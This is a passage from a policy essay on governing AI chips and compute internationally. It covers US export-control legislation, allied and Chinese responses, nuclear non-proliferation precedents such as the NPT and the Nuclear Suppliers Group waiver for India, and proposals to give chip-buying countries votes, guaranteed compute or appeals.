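Congressional supporters hope to pass the MATCH Act as part of the annual defence bill before the end of 2026. According to 葉, JPMorgan estimates that the proposed controls would cut ASML's 2028 revenue by 10%. Based on the company's 2025 sales, a cut of that size would be about €3.3 billion a year. In Japan, Tokyo Electron, Nikon and Canon face the same pressure.

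The losses would spread beyond the toolmakers' home countries. Two of ASML's main suppliers, Zeiss and Trumpf, are German. Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, according to *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), in which the Chinese state news agency Xinhua summarises a Politico report. After the meeting, the EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed" and offered Washington closer coordination on an equal footing.

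This offer would help governments more than companies. ASML would lose the same sales whether the Netherlands agreed to the bill's limits or the bill imposed them. The Dutch government would gain a say in later decisions, and perhaps an American promise not to add further limits unilaterally. ASML would benefit only if the Dutch government used its say to obtain narrower controls or longer notice.

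South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips at large factories in China that need American tools and parts. In 2025 the United States announced that it would end the companies' standing permission to supply these factories, then gave them approval for 2026 only. South Korea would benefit greatly from a rule requiring several years' notice before any such change, even if it had no vote.

China can also punish allies that join. After the Dutch government intervened in 2025 at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based in the Netherlands, China blocked exports of the company's chips, and carmakers around the world ran short within weeks. Gore-Langton uses the episode to show what could happen if ASML had to stop servicing machines in China. If members of a supplier regime published their votes, as Buchanan and Keohane's standard of openness suggests they should, China would know which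 governments to retaliate against. Members could promise to share the losses from retaliation, and smaller states would be unwise to join without that promise.

The allies depend on American protection, which weakens their bargaining position. This dependence also gives them a reason to prefer fixed rules, because without them the United States can bring up troop deployments and tariffs when negotiating over chips.

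### China as a buyer and a supplier

Better access to American chips, the obvious thing to offer China, may appeal to it less than it once did. The Chinese government has restricted imports of the H200. According to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, it let ByteDance and Tencent import some under case-by-case licences in August 2026, by which time Chinese chips had taken over much of the market. Most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland. The government is building its own chip industry and may not want a foreign supply so reliable that Chinese companies stop buying domestic chips.

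China has shown that it can also deny supplies. It introduced export controls on some rare earths, metals used in magnets and precision machinery, in April 2025 and greatly expanded them that October. The expanded rules would have required a Chinese licence for some goods made abroad if listed Chinese materials made up at least 0.1% of their value. The United States uses the same method for chips made with American technology. China paused the expansion for a year after Xi Jinping and Donald Trump met in South Korea, then extended the pause to 10 January 2027, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

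China treated gallium, germanium and antimony similarly. It banned their sale to the United States in 2024 and has suspended the ban until 27 January 2027, but it still forbids sales to American military users, according to *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) in the state newspaper Global Times. A Chinese expert quoted in the article calls the suspension a sign of goodwill. China could also easily end a two-month suspension if the MATCH Act becomes law.

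Ikenberry's reasoning could apply to China. China's hold on minerals will probably weaken as other countries open mines and refineries, so Beijing may get better terms now than in ten years. It could, for example, guarantee mineral supplies in return for a guaranteed supply of chips or chipmaking tools. Each side could then respond to a broken promise by stopping its own deliveries.

In October 2026 China proposed controls on exports of 23 AI technologies. The draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data and of AI agents that serve defence or critical infrastructure. It also covers design technology for stacked AI chips, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). Access to Chinese AI through websites, apps and programming interfaces would remain unrestricted, and Chinese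 companies running their own computing centres abroad would get simpler licensing, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Foreign customers could therefore keep using Chinese AI as a service, which the supplier can withdraw, but would find it harder to obtain the underlying technology.

### China's proposed organization

China has also proposed its own body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang announced in July 2025, with headquarters in Shanghai. Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026), in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*, compared the plan with 14 other international bodies, laws and statements on AI. They scored each on a scale from protecting rights and safety to promoting sovereignty and development, and separately on how open its membership was. WAICO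 was the only proposed or existing organization that was open to any sovereign state, had no test of political values and focused on development. None of the eight Western and like-minded bodies in the comparison made development central.

The scores come from founding statements, which are usually more generous than the rules that follow. Guey and colleagues also gave each body up to five points for having a charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and defined members. In June 2026 WAICO had one point, and nobody had yet settled who would fund it or make its decisions.

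A country without chips would value an invitation from WAICO as recognition, and would value it more if Chinese chips came with it. Membership would not help it buy from Nvidia or TSMC. WAICO would also exclude Taiwan, because China does not accept it as a sovereign state. Guey and colleagues think WAICO is most likely to become a caucus where developing countries agree on positions to take elsewhere. It might still affect the supply of compute if its members bargained together over minerals, data-centre sites or market access.

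### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In September 2026 the two governments set up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI in Shenzhen that November. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Catherine Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay under human control. Voice of America reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement released after the talks included this.

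None of the published commitments covers chip sales, limits on training, inspections or joint licences. The two governments have dealt with chips and minerals through trade talks, where they exchange concessions that they can later withdraw.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* needs them to go much further. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) considers when a country that is ahead would sign such a treaty. In a simplified version of its reasoning, an equal agreement is worth 1, winning the race is worth 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe is worth zero. If the leader has an 80% chance of winning and racing carries a 20% risk of catastrophe, the expected value of racing is 0.8 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.96, so the leader should sign. If it puts the risk at 10%, the expected value is 1.08, and it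 should refuse unless the other side offers concessions worth at least 0.08. China's minerals could be one such concession. The two governments would also have to estimate the risk of catastrophe, about which experts disagree widely.

A narrower agreement would be easier to reach. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that rivals could cooperate to keep AI chips from terrorists and other rogue actors, as the nuclear powers cooperated to keep bomb material from them. Washington and Beijing would both gain, and neither would have to stop developing AI. Third countries would face a risk, however, because the two governments would decide who counted as a rogue actor. A Brazilian company that Nvidia is barred from supplying can now try Huawei, but it would lose that option if Washington and Beijing agreed to honour each other's refusals.

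### Restraint in exchange for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is the main precedent for offering something to states outside the group of suppliers. Members without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and they accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Under Article VI, all members must negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. Almost every country has joined. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have not, and North Korea says it has left.

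*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a similar exchange, called the Secure Chips Agreement. Only countries whose AI regulation met an international agency's standards could import the most advanced chips. Suppliers would track the chips with a registry like the draft treaty's, backed by random audits. According to the study, each item controlled by the main nuclear export regime has between six and 59 manufacturers, whereas many steps in making AI chips have only one to three. Chip suppliers could therefore enforce the agreement more strictly than nuclear suppliers, and a country they refused would find it harder to buy elsewhere.

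Countries without nuclear weapons had more to offer in the non-proliferation bargain than countries without chips would have in a deal over AI computing power. Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany could probably have built bombs in the 1960s, so their promise not to was valuable. A country without chips can hardly threaten to build a leading AI model. It can offer other kinds of help, but their value varies greatly by country. Malaysia and Singapore can catch smugglers and check who rents their data centres. Chile has copper and lithium, and the Gulf states have cheap energy and capital. Many poor countries can offer too little of any of these to interest a chip supplier.

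Suppliers would also have to restrain themselves, and the nuclear record on this is discouraging. In 2000 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty agreed on 13 practical steps towards disarmament, the first of which was to bring a treaty banning nuclear tests into force soon. The United States has still not ratified the test ban, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. In a compute treaty, the equivalent of Article VI, the Non-Proliferation Treaty's disarmament clause, would require American and Chinese companies to accept the same audits and training limits as everyone else, which present export controls do not do.

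Critics say the controls already place too heavy a burden on poor countries. *The LLM Mirage* (2026) calls their effect "enforced technological underdevelopment", because countries that cannot build their own systems have to rent services from rich ones. It adds that people in Africa, South-East Asia and Latin America face more immediate harm from imported surveillance tools, which the controls miss because they need little computing power. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes a cycle in which investment in AI brings influence over the rules, and that influence attracts more investment.

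The first complaint is stronger against caps on chips than against oversight thresholds. A rule that applies only to the world's largest training runs would affect no company in Kenya or Peru today, but a cap on a whole country's chips can stop a university from buying a cluster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a related concern about countries in a "Compute Desert", which have no significant AI chips on their soil and so have little chance of influencing AI by regulating chips.

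### The supplier cartel and the exception for India

In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. In response, seven supplier states formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets conditions for nuclear exports by consensus. Governments outside the group have long called it a cartel. The word is inexact, since members compete on price, but the complaint is mainly about who makes the rules. The Non-Proliferation Treaty promised its members access to peaceful nuclear technology, and a group that most of them did not belong to then decided the terms.

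The value of membership became clear in 2011, when the group tightened its conditions for selling technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Many members wanted to require buyers to have accepted the Additional Protocol, a stronger inspection agreement. Brazil had not accepted it, but as a member it could block the change. Under the final text, buyers can instead take part in a regional system of nuclear accounts, and the one that Brazil runs with Argentina qualifies.

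India got an exception to the Nuclear Suppliers Group's rules without joining the group. It had tested nuclear weapons again in 1998 and had never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so the rules barred most nuclear sales to it. The United States wanted India as a partner and drafted a waiver, which the group's 45 members adopted by consensus on 6 September 2008, according to the group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008). India agreed to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under inspection, match the group's export controls, refrain from spreading enrichment technology and continue its pause in testing. Suppliers could then sell to the inspected reactors. The members also asked the group's chair to consult India about changes to the rules, though India could not vote on them, according to the *Text of the India-related waiver by the Nuclear Suppliers’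 Group (NSG)* (2008).

On the day of the decision, India's foreign minister welcomed a "clean waiver" (Mukherjee 2008). WILPF, a women's peace organisation, said that the waiver broke the rules of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and condemned the pressure the United States had put on six governments that opposed it. Each of the six (Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland) could have blocked the waiver, but none did.

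The waiver brought more Indian reactors under inspection than a refusal would have. But other countries had given up nuclear weapons for access to civilian technology, and they could see that India had obtained the access and kept its weapons. India had a large market and strategic value to the United States. The United States followed much the same pattern in July 2026 when it decided to ease chip sales to the Emirates, citing their investments and military help. A compute agreement would lose support quickly if buyers that followed the rules saw stronger states negotiate exceptions.

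### Seats, guaranteed compute, appeals and the United Nations

People who want to give buyers more protection usually suggest one of four remedies.

| Remedy | What a buyer gets | What suppliers give up | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seats | Votes on rules and refusals | Control over some decisions | Suppliers can outvote buyers unless the rule prevents it |
| Guaranteed compute | A fixed quantity of chips or computing time | Some sales and some leverage | Suppliers can stop deliveries |
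| Appeals | Reasons and an independent review | Freedom to refuse without explanation | No influence over the rules themselves |
| A United Nations role | A public hearing open to every member state | Very little | No power over licences |

Seats give buyers little influence if suppliers have a majority. The fund that helps developing countries replace chemicals that harm the ozone layer avoids this problem by requiring support from both groups. Its committee has seven members from developing countries and seven from richer ones, and when it votes, a proposal needs two-thirds of all votes and a majority of each group.

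In the earlier voting example, a majority vote of three suppliers denied the harmless buyer with probability 0.104 and the dangerous buyer with probability 0.896. If denial also required a majority of three buyer states with equally good judgement, those probabilities would fall to about 0.01 and 0.80. That looks like a good tradeoff if buyer states vote on their judgement, but they may hesitate to refuse one of their own. If each voted to deny the dangerous buyer only half the time, the probability of stopping it would be 0.45, which suppliers would be unlikely to accept.

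Guaranteed compute would be more useful than a vote to a country that wants to train its own researchers. Suppliers could set aside about 88,000 chips, a tenth of the number Washington had approved for Chinese-tied companies by May 2026. Divided equally among the roughly 160 countries where the large cloud companies in the Oxford study had no AI chips, that would give each country about 550. Running at half their peak speed, 550 H200s would take six weeks to perform 10²⁴ operations. That is far below the frontier but enough for models in local languages and a good deal of scientific work. Chips delivered outright would be safer for these countries than cloud credits, but many would also need money for electricity, buildings and engineers.

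An appeals process like the ombudsperson process described earlier would burden suppliers the least. It would help a company that officials had mistaken for another, but not a country that the rules themselves put in the wrong group.

The United Nations has created two bodies that every country can take part in or learn from. In August 2025 the General Assembly established a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel writes an annual report on AI's risks and opportunities but does not recommend policies. The Assembly appointed the experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with the United States opposed, and planned Dialogue meetings in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel could publish reliable figures on which countries have compute, and a government could use the Dialogue to ask suppliers publicly why they had denied it compute. But the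 Assembly limited both bodies to non-military matters, and suppliers usually justify chip controls on military grounds.

A majority in the UN General Assembly cannot make suppliers sell. In 2021 China sponsored a resolution on peaceful uses of technology that urged governments to drop export restrictions incompatible with their treaty obligations. It passed with support mainly from developing countries, while the United States and most of its allies voted against it and kept their controls.

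Wider agreements on AI have also struggled to include all the major countries. More than 60 countries, including China, India and Brazil, endorsed the statement of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, but the United States and Britain refused, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Giving the Security Council authority over chips would give a veto to Russia but not to the Netherlands, South Korea or Japan.

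### Whether a small club would open up

Opponents of a suppliers' club say that it would replace control by one state with control by five or six, and that the added states would be rich allies of the first. They argue that a buyer in Nairobi or São Paulo would still have no vote. Supporters reply that a small group can start sooner and admit others later.

Nuclear controls include both a group that expanded and one that stayed closed. The Nuclear Suppliers Group grew from seven members to 48, including Brazil, South Africa and China, but most of the newcomers had nuclear goods to export, and the group had already written its main rules. Late entrants can still block others from joining. China joined in 2004 and has used the consensus rule to keep India out since India applied in 2016. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, only states that had tested a weapon before 1967 are recognised as nuclear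 powers, so that privileged group is permanently closed.

A club that decides by consensus also becomes harder to join as it grows, just as a new control is harder to agree among Wassenaar's 42 members than among six. Countries that wait to see whether the club works may therefore be unable to join later.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, avoided this problem. Fewer than 30 countries and the European Community signed it at first, and it restricted trade in those chemicals with outsiders, much as a compute club would restrict chips. But any country could join by ratifying it, with no vote by existing members. Developing countries with low consumption had ten extra years to comply, and an amendment in 1990 created the fund with equal representation. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. The bargain was easier than one over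 AI would be, because the chemicals gave no country a military advantage and industry soon had substitutes for them.

A compute club could still copy the entry rule. Its founders could publish the conditions for membership, let inspectors decide whether an applicant met them, and admit every applicant that did. They could also commit to reserving votes for buyers by a fixed date. Suppliers would object that a hostile government might meet the formal conditions and still divert its chips, so they would probably insist on a way to suspend members. If suspension required a majority of suppliers and a majority of buyers, suppliers would find it harder to use as a substitute for vetoing entry.

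Most proposals let the founders decide whom to admit. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would keep its American-Chinese council small so that it can act quickly, and would let states with particular leverage join later, perhaps the Netherlands and South Korea. A country without chips, factories or scarce minerals has no such leverage, so the founders would have no reason to admit it.
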